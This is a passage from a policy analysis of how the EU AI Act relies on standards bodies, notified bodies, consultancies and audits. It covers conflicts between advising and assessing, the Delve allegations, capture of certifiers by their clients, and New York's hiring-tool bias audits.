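In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was not planning any common specifications. It would reconsider if it assessed the finished standards and found them deficient, and in the meantime it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Its stated reason is that standards reflect the state of the art and a consensus of industry and society. There may be a practical reason too. The Commission says it has the expertise to review the standards, but writing seven of them would be a much larger task. Still, the possibility that it could adopt common specifications gives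 it some leverage over CEN and CENELEC, because these would replace part of their work.

### What two court rulings changed

Harmonised standards are private texts with legal effects, and the Court of Justice of the EU has twice ruled on the consequences.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish dispute over crushed stone for a building, the Court of Justice held that it can interpret a harmonised standard because the standard forms part of EU law. If two notified bodies read the accuracy standard differently and the dispute reaches a national court, that court can therefore ask the Court of Justice which reading is right. Neither the standards committee nor the certifier has final authority over what the standard means. But this process takes years, and somebody must first bring a case.

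The ruling also stressed the Commission's duty to monitor the work of the standards bodies and check the result. The Commission says it responded with new guidance for its officials, closer involvement in the drafting and a different way of publishing references. It still maintains that it may not interfere with the technical content as long as a standard follows the proper procedure and matches the law. The distinction between technical content and legal compliance is clear enough for the shape of a plug but much less clear for AI, because the choice between an average and a worst-group rate is technical and also decides whom the law protects.

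Two organisations asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards on toys. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them, because people must be able to read the law. Anyone wrongly stopped at a stadium should therefore be able to read the harmonised standard that the firm says it followed.

The Commission reads the ruling narrowly, arguing that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal. Drafts, minutes and experts' contributions remain confidential, and the committee's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who said what without consent, unless the official minutes record it. An outsider could learn that the standard permits a plain average, but not who proposed it or which alternatives the committee rejected. The ruling also doesn't give the public access to the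 certifier's checklist or the firm's technical documentation, which contain many of the choices that decide an individual case.

The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and considered the Commission's review of the standards meaningful, but she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

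### What limits an assessor's discretion

A notified body can't interpret "appropriate" however it likes. If the firm has followed a harmonised standard, an assessor who asks for more must have grounds for thinking the firm still doesn't meet the legal requirement. This protects the firm from arbitrary demands, but it can also protect a weak standard. For example, a notified body that would prefer a limit for each group may find it hard to insist on one if the standard limits only the average. Member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a standard they consider inadequate, and the Commission can then restrict it or withdraw its reference.

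Guidelines are another limit. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) summarises the draft guidelines that the Commission published in 2026 on which systems are high-risk, but these don't cover how accurate such a system must be. Article 96 also requires guidelines on applying the requirements themselves, which would help most if they included worked examples like the one with the four groups. Courts don't have to follow the guidelines, but a notified body that ignored them would have to explain why.

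Article 38 requires the Commission to ensure that notified bodies coordinate in a sectoral group, and national authorities to ensure that their bodies take part. The notified bodies could agree, for instance, that a false-alert limit applies to every group of spectators, and the firm would then gain nothing by looking for a more lenient assessor. But because they earn their money from the same kinds of clients, they could also agree on an undemanding reading, which they would all then apply consistently. The outcome depends partly on whether they have the independence and expertise that their designation requires.

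Appeals mostly correct wrongful refusals, because a firm that has been refused a certificate knows the reasons and has a strong incentive to challenge them. If the notified body was too lenient, the firm won't complain, and the members of group D don't have the test results. They can complain to a market surveillance authority, but only once the system is in use. A notified body that wants to avoid disputes therefore has a reason to be lenient, at least in the short term.

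Bisconti and Galisai suggest a more technical limit. Because an AI system may give different answers each time it runs, they would call a test reproducible if the measured properties stay stable under controlled variation. Standards could require confidence intervals for safety-relevant metrics and require providers to supply a test environment in which outsiders can repeat the measurements. In the stadium example, a second assessor could then rerun the test, find the same 60 false alerts in group D, and see which choice had turned them into a pass.

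## What do consultancies do, and when does advice conflict with assessment?

A provider can pay for help with any of these choices, from the error threshold to the wording of the intended purpose. Law firms, accounting firms, specialist consultancies and software companies sell this help, and none of them needs accreditation to do so. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) names specialists such as Luminos.law, a law firm that audits algorithms, and Credo AI, which sells compliance software with "policy packs" for the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001.

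### What a client buys, in order

Suppose twelve people run the firm that makes the software for ranking job applicants, and none of them has read the AI Act.

A company first needs to know whether its AI system is high-risk, which is a typical question for a law firm. If it is, a consultant carries out a gap analysis, which compares the company's current practices with each requirement. The consultant might find, for example, that the company measures accuracy but has no record of where its training data came from.

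A consultancy or software vendor supplies templates for an AI policy, a risk register and a procedure for reporting incidents. The vendor's software may also collect evidence, such as a log of who approved each change to the model. Templates save a lot of time, but they make it easy for a firm to adopt a procedure that nobody follows.

For the risk assessment, the adviser interviews the developers, lists ways the software could harm applicants and proposes tests. The adviser may also suggest the threshold, and so decide in practice whether an error limit applies to each group or only to the average.

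The firm then needs the internal audit that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. Almost everyone on its team of twelve has worked on the product, so the firm hires an outsider. If it hires the consultant who wrote the procedures, the consultant is checking their own work.

The adviser prepares the firm for the certifier's audit by putting the records in order and rehearsing interviews with staff. Rehearsal helps nervous staff explain what they do, but it makes their answers weaker evidence. After the audit, the adviser can propose corrections, which the auditors are not allowed to do.

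### Decisions that no certifier sees

The opinion on whether the system is high-risk may matter more than all the later work. Under Article 6 of the Act, a provider can treat a system with a listed use as not high-risk if, for example, it only performs a preparatory task for an assessment. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling roughly means automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics. Ranking applicants by how well they are likely to do a job almost certainly counts as profiling, while software that only puts CVs into a uniform format might not. An adviser could therefore suggest removing the ranking function, or just calling it "sorting" in the paperwork and leaving the product unchanged.

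If the firm concludes that its system is not high-risk, it needs no conformity assessment, so no certifier reads the adviser's reasoning. The firm must still register the system, and the original Act would have made it publish "a short summary of the grounds" for that conclusion (reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*). Lawmakers deleted that requirement in 2026 to reduce costs. The European Commission's current *Annex VIII* still requires the entry to give the system's intended purpose and the exception on which the provider relies. A rejected applicant could learn that the firm relied on the exception for preparatory tasks, but not why it thought the exception applied. The entry names the adviser only if the adviser submits it for the firm.

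An authority that wants to see the full reasoning must first choose this system from among many. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) should help advisers and authorities interpret Article 6 the same way. But the guidelines are not binding, and a doubtful opinion could stand for years because nobody challenges it.

Clients usually hope to hear that their system is not high-risk, which gives advisers an incentive to say so. But an adviser who says the system is high-risk can then sell a gap analysis and the work that follows. It is hard to predict which incentive is stronger, and it probably depends on whether the adviser sells only opinions or those services too.

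An adviser who helps a provider draft the intended purpose of an AI component in a product can influence how the component is classified. According to the preamble of the 2026 amendments, an AI component has a safety function if its intended purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. However, a component whose failure would endanger people counts as a safety component regardless of how the provider describes it.

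Advice can also determine who assesses a high-risk system. If an adviser persuades the stadium firm that it has applied the relevant standard in full, the firm can use internal control and avoid the notified body. Article 43 mentions only internal control for hiring software, but Langenbucher reports that legal commentators think a provider may still choose a notified body. That would be difficult because the codes for designating notified bodies cover regulated products and biometrics but not hiring. A cautious provider of ranking software would probably have to buy a private assessment instead.

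### Why small firms need advisers

Most companies in the EU are small or medium-sized, and a firm of twelve people can't employ a lawyer, a statistician and an auditor. Langenbucher also describes a translation problem, in which AI researchers disagree on what "fairness" or "explainability" means, programmers are used to precise concepts, and managers are still learning the basics of AI. An adviser who has worked on many similar products can tell the programmers which test would address a vague legal phrase and tell the managers what the result means.

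Good preparation can also improve the system itself, as it did for the art installation's emotion recognition model. That project does not show that paid advisers usually improve the systems they work on.

The European Union's 2026 amendments may reduce demand for some of this work. They require the Commission to create a simplified form for smaller companies' technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept. They also extend the option of a simplified quality management system from microenterprises to all small and medium-sized firms. By September 2027, the Commission must publish a voluntary template for the plan to monitor a product after sale. Free official templates could replace some commercial ones, but firms will still have to work out which harms to look for.

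### The rules that separate advice from assessment

An adviser works for the client and doesn't have to be neutral. A conflict arises when the adviser, or someone who shares the adviser's income, also decides whether the client passes. The table shows how two standards for certifiers and Article 31 of the AI Act address this conflict. The standards are the 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 17021-1, for certifiers of management systems, and the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17065, for certifiers of products. The right-hand column follows the European Commission's *Article 31*.

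| Situation | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | ISO/IEC 17065 | Article 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The certifier, or a company it controls, gives advice | Forbidden for management systems, whoever the client is | Forbidden for the certifier's own clients | Forbidden if it might conflict with independent judgement |
| The certifier carries out a client's internal audit | Forbidden for certified clients; otherwise a two-year wait before certification | Forbidden if the scheme also evaluates the management system | No specific rule |
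| A related company has advised the client | A significant threat to impartiality; a two-year wait is a recognised remedy | Allowed if impartiality is safe and managers and decision-makers are separate | No specific rule; the body must safeguard impartiality throughout its organisation |
| An employee has advised the client | No part in that client's certification; two years is the recognised minimum | No review or decision for a period the certifier sets, often two years | No waiting period |

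Article 31 is broad but doesn't define consultancy, and it mentions subsidiaries and associated bodies only in its confidentiality rule. A notifying authority will therefore probably rely on the two standards for the details.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not count training as consultancy as long as the trainer gives only generic information. A certifier may therefore teach a public course on ISO/IEC 42001 and later audit companies that attended. Rewriting one participant's impact assessment during the course would be consultancy. It is harder to separate training from consultancy when the course is held at a single company, because staff will naturally ask about their own product. Article 31 of the EU AI Act has no exception for training, so a notified body would have to show that the course could not affect its judgement.

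Some corporate groups include both a consultancy and a certifier. If the certifier controls the consultancy, ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids the consultancy from advising on management systems. If the two are sister companies under one parent, the certifier has to deal with the threat to its impartiality, usually by waiting two years after the advice ends before certifying the client. For example, if the consultancy finished advising the ranking firm in March 2027, the certifier would wait until March 2029 to certify the firm's management system.

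ISO/IEC 17065 has looser rules for sister companies. It sets no waiting period, so one could advise the stadium firm while the other assesses its product, provided that the two had separate managers and decision-makers and nothing else compromised impartiality. This matters because Europe's accreditation bodies prefer this standard for Annex VII assessments. Even with separate staff, the parent still has an interest in keeping a client that pays both companies. A notifying authority could still object under Article 31, but it would have to rely on the general duty of impartiality.

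Neither standard binds a software vendor that recommends the auditor. But both forbid the certifier to market its services as linked to a consultancy's, and both require it to act if a consultancy claims that certification would be easier, faster or cheaper with that certifier. A vendor is arguably not a consultancy if it only stores a client's records, but it comes close to being one if it writes the client's procedures.

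A vendor's referrals can influence an auditor even if no money changes hands. An auditor who gets forty clients a year from one vendor risks losing all forty by failing too many of them. The audit firm Boulay argues in *Delve Allegations Raise Concerns for Automated Compliance* that software platforms should not decide who audits their customers, and advertises that it does not depend on them for new business. The argument is sound, though Boulay has a commercial interest in making it.

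### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American compliance software company, of an extreme version of this arrangement. The case concerned information security, not AI. Delve's customers wanted ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls. According to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, Delve claimed more than 1,500 customers and charged some of them only $6,000 to $15,000 for a package.

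DeepDelver's *Delve* alleges that the company Delve acted as auditor itself by generating assessments and tests in advance. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises further accusations that Delve fabricated evidence and sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks.

Delve denied this. It said that it does not issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the allegedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* quotes a reply in which Delve called the templates "starting points only" and said customers must review and finalise them. Accorp, an audit firm that the allegations linked to Delve, denied any affiliation with it, according to the blog Development Corporate.

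Much of the dispute is about identical wording. DeepDelver noted that every leaked report used the same language about how effective a certain security procedure was. Delve replied that overlap is normal because customers adopt the same set of controls. That would explain identical descriptions of a control better than identical conclusions about whether it works. But auditors use stock phrases when a test finds no problems, so the wording alone does not prove that nobody carried out the test. The auditors' working papers would be better evidence, since they should show which records someone examined and when.

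These are accusations and denials, not findings by a court or regulator. Captain Compliance, itself a compliance vendor, reports that Delve also left the start-up programme Y Combinator, but its departure doesn't establish what the auditors did. A customer of a compliance vendor can still choose its own auditor, ask whether the vendor pays or receives anything for referrals, and ask the auditor who drafted the conclusions.

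### What binds consultancies

Consultancies are subject to general laws on fraud and misleading advertising, and clients can sue them under their contracts for negligent advice. Lawyers and auditors also need licences and can lose them. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, the United States barred auditors from selling various consulting services to the companies they audit. Software vendors and independent AI consultants usually have no comparable professional regulator. Under the AI Act, the provider remains responsible for its system no matter who wrote the documents.

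Langenbucher asks whether reputation could discipline this market. The paper uses the term "AI-gatekeepers" for outsiders who monitor, validate or certify compliance with AI rules, and divides them into three groups: established firms such as auditors and law firms, new specialists, and bodies with public accreditation, such as notified bodies. The argument for reputation, which comes from research on financial markets, is that an auditor with many clients has little reason to risk its good name to please one of them.

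Suppose an auditor has 100 clients that pay equal fees, and would lose one by reporting honestly but all of them if it were caught being dishonest. Counting only one year's fees, dishonesty pays if the chance of exposure is below 1%. For a new firm with two clients, the threshold is 50%. New specialists therefore have less reason to be strict, and Langenbucher thinks it may be rational for them to issue overly positive certificates. Established firms have more to lose, but they may also sell consulting to the companies they audit. In either case, concern for reputation does little to keep audits honest if outsiders can't tell a bad audit from a good one.

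The paper therefore proposes that gatekeepers publish their testing methods and standards in general form, and give each client a short certificate or score that does not reveal how the client met the requirements. Rival auditors and lawmakers could then compare methods, and developers could prepare for the tests. Langenbucher accepts that auditors would lose some of their trade secrets and that immature methods might become fixed too early.

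The paper also proposes accreditation and independence rules modelled on those for notified bodies. The client would have something like an audit committee, to give the gatekeeper a contact who understands AI and is independent of management.

In the stadium example, publishing methods would have let anyone see whether an assessor applied the limit for false alerts to each group. But the score alone would still not have shown the result for group D. The proposal is based on theory and comparison with finance, and nobody has yet tested it on AI auditors.

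### Advisers and assessors that use AI

Advisers and assessors have begun to use AI in their own work. *AI for conformity assessments*, from RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reports on a conference panel about how notified bodies and makers of healthcare products use AI. Germer's (2026) opinion piece, *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself*, argues that large firms' recent failures to control hallucinations (facts that an AI system invents) strengthen the case against relying on AI for auditing.

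The problem is more serious for some tasks than others. A language model can compare a thousand pages and find that the risk assessment mentions 10,000 test subjects per group while the test report mentions 500, but it cannot determine from the documents alone whether anyone ran the test. If the firm's adviser drafts the risk assessment with one model and the notified body checks it with a similar one, both models may miss the same harm. An assessor can reduce that risk by examining the original test records or repeating some of the tests. Article 31 requires notified bodies to be able to evaluate their subcontractors' work, but no equivalent rule covers work they delegate to software.

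## Do interpretive choices shift power to intermediaries?

Critics of the AI Act say it moves power from lawmakers to intermediaries such as standards committees and certifiers. This claim can be tested if an intermediary is said to gain power when its reading of a rule decides outcomes, others copy that reading, and nobody with authority reviews it. The claim is hard to judge if "power" only means having a choice to make, because every auditor and programmer makes choices.

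Suppose the notified body for the stadium system accepts an average rate of false alerts and ignores the higher rate for group D. Its interpretation decides the outcome, because the firm can now sell the system. If other notified bodies then accept averages too, and no authority or court reviews the question, the first body has in effect written a rule. But if a market surveillance authority steps in a month later and orders the firm to correct the rate for group D, the notified body's decision was only provisional.

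Whether power has shifted also depends on the comparison. Lawmakers never set an error rate for face recognition, so no certifier took that decision away from them. Smuha and Yeung (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, compare the Act with EU data protection law, which also contains broad principles. Under data protection law, public authorities write guidance on what those principles mean, usually after publishing a draft for comment. Under the AI Act, Smuha and Yeung expect providers to rely on technical standards instead. By that comparison, the power to interpret has moved from public authorities to standards bodies, while parliaments have about as much of it as before.

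### Regulators, intermediaries and targets

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds a third party, the intermediary, to the usual picture of regulation, in which a regulator makes rules and a target has to follow them. The intermediary works with the regulator, directly or indirectly, to affect the target's behaviour, and can be a company, a campaign group or a public agency.

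Regulators use intermediaries for capacities they lack. Abbott and colleagues list four: operational capacity (such as enough inspectors and access to the companies), expertise, independence and legitimacy. They expect regulators to leave more interpretation to intermediaries when the rules are broad or apply to many sectors. Both are true of the AI Act.

In the Act, EU lawmakers are the regulator, providers are the main targets, and a chain of intermediaries connects them. Some intermediaries are also targets. For example, a notified body assesses the stadium firm but must itself satisfy an accreditation body or a notifying authority.

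| Intermediary | What its reading decides | How others may come to copy it | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body | What a provider must do to gain the presumption of conformity | Providers and assessors use the same text | The Commission, then the Court of Justice |
| Accreditation body | Whether a certifier is competent | Shared opinions and peer evaluation | Other accreditation bodies and its own state |
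| Notifying authority | Whether an assessor may issue certificates under the Act | Contact with other authorities | The Commission, after objections or doubts |
| Notified body | Whether a system that needs its certificate can go on sale | The sectoral group of notified bodies | Notifying and market surveillance authorities, and courts |
| Voluntary certifier | Whether a company gets a certificate | Shared audit practice | An accreditation body, if the certifier is accredited |
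| Consultancy or software vendor | Formally nothing, though a provider may adopt its advice unchanged | Templates | Nobody, as a matter of routine |
| Market surveillance authority | Whether a system may stay on sale | Contact with other authorities | Courts |

Legal powers explain only part of the table. Kutscher (2025) argues in *The EU AI Act* that expertise, money and legitimacy also give an organisation influence over how a law works. A consultancy has no authority over the firm with the ranking software, but if nobody on the firm's team of twelve has read the Act, the firm will probably adopt the consultancy's reading.

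Accreditation provides the clearest actual case of interpretive power. Jacobs and colleagues reported that an opinion from EA, the association of accreditation bodies, served in place of a rule on the standard for Annex VII assessors. The opinion affects which certifiers can qualify, and accreditation bodies across Europe can follow it. Lawmakers could overrule it at any time but had not done so. However, EA's members act as public authorities, so this is not a case of private certifiers taking power.

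### Private rule-making

The best-known criticism is Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's argument, in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), that standardisation is arguably where "the real rule-making" would occur. Providers can ignore the standards and interpret the Act themselves, but most will follow the standards because doing so is cheaper and legally safer. The standards then become the rules in practice. They also contain value judgements, such as how much risk is acceptable, yet most groups that represent the people affected have no experience of standardisation, and the European Parliament has no binding veto over them.

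They also saw a constitutional problem, because EU case law from 1958 limits how far the Commission can delegate its powers to outside bodies. The more the courts treat standards as law, the more it looks as if the Commission has delegated lawmaking to private organisations. The Court of Justice has since moved closer to treating standards as law by ruling that the public must be able to read harmonised standards, but it has left the standards system in place.

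The best reply is that public bodies now review the standards more closely than they used to. *Standardizing Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the AI Laws blog, cites the Commission's 2016 guide to product rules, which made the standards bodies entirely responsible for technical content. For AI, the Commission reviews the drafts itself, and courts can interpret the resulting standards. A standard still meets the first two conditions for power, since it decides outcomes and many providers follow it, but because of this review it does not meet the third. The review is limited because the Commission sees the committee's finished compromise and cannot easily reopen every choice behind it.

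If the Commission lacks staff with the expertise to write seven AI standards, taking the work away from the standards committees would not necessarily produce better rules. But the same shortage makes it harder for the Commission to tell when a technical choice favours the companies that proposed it.

### Oversight and redress

Smuha and Yeung are more concerned about what happens once the rules are in place. They describe public authorities as "twice-removed" from most of the work of compliance. The provider sets up its own risk management system, then uses it to decide which remaining risks are acceptable. An authority checks the result later, if at all. Scholars use the term meta-regulation for this arrangement, in which the law obliges companies to regulate themselves and supervises how they do it.

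The people who bear the risk may disagree with the provider about what is acceptable. A provider of hiring software might tolerate an error that keeps an applicant from getting a job. If the provider has followed a harmonised standard, anyone who says that the software breaks the Act has to prove it. A provider could even falsely claim to have followed the standard. Smuha and Yeung argue that nobody would know until a market surveillance authority evaluated the system, which they say it can do only if it has sufficient reasons to consider that the system presents a risk.

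The Act does give people some means of redress. Anyone who believes someone has broken it can complain to a market surveillance authority. People affected by decisions based on most listed systems can also demand an explanation from the deployer if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. But an explanation of one rejection would rarely show that the software rejects older applicants more often, because that takes data on many applicants.

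Even if a system is certified, authorities investigating it can request its technical documentation, data and model, and in exceptional cases its source code. They can also order it off the market. The provider remains legally responsible for the system whatever its certifier or adviser said, so it has a reason not to rely on an implausibly generous reading of the requirements.

Somebody can formally review almost every interpretation, but critics mainly argue that this will seldom happen. That is still a prediction, because the rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. It is plausible because the authorities check so few products of any kind today, but a few well-publicised decisions could change many providers' interpretation of a rule.

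### Who holds notified bodies to account?

Sierra (2026), in *Governance by and of Intermediaries in the European Regime of Artificial Intelligence*, focuses on notified bodies. The title's "by and of" means that notified bodies check providers while other organisations check the notified bodies through accreditation, designation and supervision. Providers keep the legal responsibility, but the system's credibility depends heavily on the notified bodies. Sierra calls the rules that hold these bodies to account "relatively thin and fragmented".

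In the stadium case, supervision is split among the accreditation body, the notifying authority and the market surveillance authority. None of them routinely repeats the assessment to check whether the certificate was correct.

Whether accountability is also thin depends on how the authorities use their powers to suspend or withdraw designations. Article 45 of the Act, which DATUREX reproduces in *Information obligations of notified bodies*, requires notified bodies to tell their notifying authority about every certificate they issue, refuse, restrict, suspend or withdraw. An authority that read these reports carefully could notice a certifier that never refuses anyone. Sierra starts from the premise that accountability is weak and asks why the EU relied on notified bodies anyway. Sierra proposes to use documents and interviews to test explanations based on interests, institutions and ideas.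 This is a research design, and it doesn't measure how well the arrangement works.

A Tilburg University article, *The gatekeeping role of notified bodies in the AI Act* (2025), treats notified bodies as both regulatory intermediaries and gatekeepers. Unlike an intermediary, which may do no more than explain a rule, a gatekeeper can stop a client by refusing to cooperate. Drawing on research about financial markets, Langenbucher notes that a gatekeeper's power is greatest when clients need its approval.

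The stadium firm needs a certificate from a notified body, but not from any particular one. If the first is unreasonably strict, the firm can try another. Competition therefore limits what a single notified body can demand, but not what they all demand, and it doesn't stop them from demanding too little.

### Capture by clients

Abbott and colleagues define capture as one participant in regulation dominating another, which can then no longer do its job independently. People usually think of companies capturing a regulator, but intermediaries add other possibilities. A company that can choose among several certifiers needs to capture only one.

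Concern for reputation may not prevent this. According to Langenbucher, a gatekeeper may value the fees from one important client more than its own reputation. Individual employees may also gain by presenting themselves as accommodating, even if this harms the firm in the long run.

If the stadium firm can make its notified body accept the plain average, the firm's reading decides the outcome and the certifier has lost its independence. Such capture gives power to providers rather than certifiers, and it would get worse if certifiers had more discretion or providers had more certifiers to choose from. Better remedies would be to have someone other than the provider choose the certifier, to rotate certifiers, or to have an authority repeat a sample of assessments. Nobody has measured how often paying clients influence notified bodies under the AI Act, so evidence on this has to come from research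 on auditors in other industries.

### A few large certifiers

A dominant certifier can be strict because it can withstand losing a client, but its own interpretation of the requirements may become the rule for a whole sector. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that notified bodies in older sectors range from the German and Austrian TÜV groups, with thousands of employees, to the Dutch Liftinstituut, which certifies lifts. They add that outsiders know little about what notified bodies do, partly because these bodies often outsource work.

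A large certifier can also be difficult to punish. Suppose one notified body has issued 60 of the 100 certificates for biometric systems. If an authority withdraws its designation, the other notified bodies may have nine months to take responsibility for those 60 systems in addition to their own 40. An authority that expects them to fail might leave a poor certifier in place. Nobody knows whether the market for AI certificates will be this concentrated, but a shortage of notified bodies would make it more likely.

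Large certifiers can influence the rules too. Abbott and colleagues warn that intermediaries may press for regulation that increases demand for their services or reduces their costs. Inspection firms, for example, tend to prefer "desk audits" of documents to visits, because desk audits cost less and give more consistent results, so they have a reason to recommend rules that an auditor can check on paper.

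*Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (Berendt, Danos et al., 2025), published by the Weizenbaum Institute, calls on the German government to press for compulsory outside audits of all high-risk systems. Two of its nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing and certification company, and the audits would create a great deal of work for such companies. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and most of the authors have no such employer. The paper also lists academics, journalists and affected communities as possible third parties, and calls for a central register of audit results. Still, a regulator that receives such advice should know who would earn money from it.

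More competition would help, but it would make capture by clients easier. Public testing laboratories might be a better remedy, because the state could use them if it had to exclude a large certifier.

Coordination between notified bodies could prevent any one of them from imposing an unusual interpretation. Medical device certifiers already coordinate. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists harmonised implementation of the device laws among the association's aims. But an interpretation that all certifiers share is much harder for a single provider or a new certifier to challenge, so public authorities should be able to see and comment on it.

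### Drift through shared templates

A rule can also change without anyone dominating anyone else. Suppose a software vendor's template for assessing hiring software has fields for sex and ethnicity but none for age, and two hundred providers use it. Auditors come to expect the template and begin to question providers who use a different one. After a few years, "assess the risk of discrimination" means "complete these two fields", although no lawmaker, standards committee or certifier decided that age was unimportant.

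This invented example illustrates what Abbott and colleagues say about institutions in general, that practices which appear to succeed can become norms people take for granted. The remedy is to publish the templates, let affected people criticise them, and occasionally test a product without using a template. A more honest auditor would not solve the problem, because honest auditors may all use the same template. Breaking up a large certifier would not help either if its successors kept the template.

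Templates also make results easier to compare. *MARLA* (2026), a proposal for how regulators could learn from the AI Act in practice, points out that if each company translates the Act's duties into tests in its own way, the results are hard to compare across companies, sectors and countries. With results in a common form, an authority could spot unusual ones. So the aim should be templates that somebody is responsible for correcting, and an official template at least has a known author.

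### Most providers never meet a certifier

The claim that interpretive choices shift power to intermediaries is weakest where the Act doesn't require third-party assessment. Outside biometrics, providers assess their own systems for the uses listed in the Act, so any discretion the standards leave belongs to them and any advisers they hire. For these systems, it is more accurate to say that power stays with the companies the Act is meant to control.

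Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius predicted in 2021 that the Act's own notified bodies might never be needed, even for biometrics, because they would lose their compulsory role once standards existed. They reported that the Commission expected the standards to be ready in time. The standards are late, so notified bodies may now get more work than predicted, but they will lose some of it as each standard is finished. In this area, standards bodies gain influence partly at the expense of notified bodies.

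Leaving certifiers out deprives the regulator of information, because intermediaries see how a rule works in many companies and can report which parts are unclear or easy to evade. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected large gaps in this knowledge if there were hardly any notified bodies. For example, a certifier that had assessed thirty hiring systems could report that most of them used the same weak test. Thirty providers assessing themselves might miss this pattern, because each may think its own test is normal.

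Customers could still demand certification. Langenbucher finds that laws on AI rarely require audits, but thinks market participants will probably come to expect some kind of outside gatekeeper. If large employers bought only certified hiring software, a private certifier could decide whether a provider stayed in business, and Article 31, which regulates notified bodies, would not apply to it. Such demand is perhaps the most likely way for private certifiers to gain power over the majority of high-risk systems.

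### Finland, where the intermediaries are public

Public authorities can also be intermediaries. In *If The Authorities Do Not Have Sufficient Resources*, Tervo, Väyrynen and Iivari (2026) studied how Finland began to implement Article 70 of the Act, which requires member states to appoint national authorities. They treat these authorities as intermediaries between the EU and the companies that must follow the Act.

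Tervo and colleagues found that the authorities were themselves a source of uncertainty for companies. The paper's full title contains a warning that authorities without enough resources could become "a bottleneck and a hindrance" to the adoption of AI. They recommend that lawmakers evaluate possible authorities by their capacities as intermediaries, and that national and EU authorities set up ways to cooperate.

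The study weakens the case for leaving all interpretation to the state. A public authority has more legitimacy than a certifier paid by its clients, but it is little help to a company that wants to know what "appropriate" means if nobody there can answer. The authority can also influence outcomes by being slow, since some companies will postpone a product while they wait. However, this is a case study of one country at an early stage. It identifies uncertainty about authorities but does not compare them with private certifiers, so it does not show which would interpret the Act better.

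### What would settle the question

So far, the evidence mostly shows that intermediaries have an opportunity to gain power. The Act leaves broad choices to others, the standards committee is making many of them, and EA has already issued an opinion that fills a gap lawmakers left. In the Finnish study, companies felt the effects of weak intermediaries. But capture, concentration and drift among AI certifiers are still predictions based on theory and other industries, because notified bodies have issued few, if any, certificates under the Act.

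The reports that notified bodies must send to their authorities could provide a first test. Suppose one body refuses 2 of 40 applicants and another refuses 8 of 40. The first may be too lenient, or its clients may have been better prepared. With so few cases, a gap at least this large would also arise by chance about 9% of the time if both bodies were equally strict.

A better comparison may come from the systems that the AI Office supervises. The Commission seems to choose the notified body for those systems, while providers of other systems choose their own. If the same notified body were stricter with similar systems when the Commission had chosen it, that would be good evidence that choosing their own assessor gives providers power over the result.

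## What have outside audits of algorithms and AI developers shown?

Some kinds of outside audit already have a track record, unlike certification under the AI Act. Employers in New York City have needed an independent audit of certain hiring tools since July 2023. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for an audit every year. Some leading AI developers also let outsiders test their models, usually under private contracts.

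| | Hiring tools in New York | Large platforms in the EU | Leading AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria | The city prescribes the calculation but no pass mark | The law sets broad duties, and the auditor judges whether the platform met them | Mostly the developer and the assessor |
| What the auditor can see | What the employer and the software vendor hand over | All relevant data and premises | Mostly public information, and more if the developer agrees |
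| What the public can see | A summary of the results | The report, without confidential parts | Often only what the developer agrees to release |

### What New York's bias audit measures

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), software meets this test if its score or ranking is the only factor in the decision, counts for more than any other factor, or is used to overrule a conclusion that the employer reached by other means. An employer using such software must have a bias audit less than a year old, publish a summary of it, and tell candidates about the software at least ten business days before using it.

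Suppose a New York employer buys the ranking software from the firm of twelve. If the employer gives the ranking more weight than the interview, the law applies, and the employer, not the firm, has to make sure there is an audit. Another employer could use the same software without an audit by giving the ranking and the interview equal weight. Applicants can't see these weights, so they can't tell which employer the law covers.

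The auditor calculates a selection rate for each group, which is the share of its applicants whom the software selects. Dividing that by the rate of the most selected group gives the impact ratio. The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. These figures come from an example in the city's rule:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
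|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.98 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

An auditor who compared only men with women would find almost no difference, but the combined groups show larger gaps. American regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which an impact ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and calls for a closer look. In the full example, only Native American women fall below 0.8, and if the software had selected one more of them, their ratio would have been 0.90. These 17 women make up less than 2% of the data, and the auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that small. The auditor must justify the omission and still report the group's selection rate.

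Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. In another example in the rule, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. The employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

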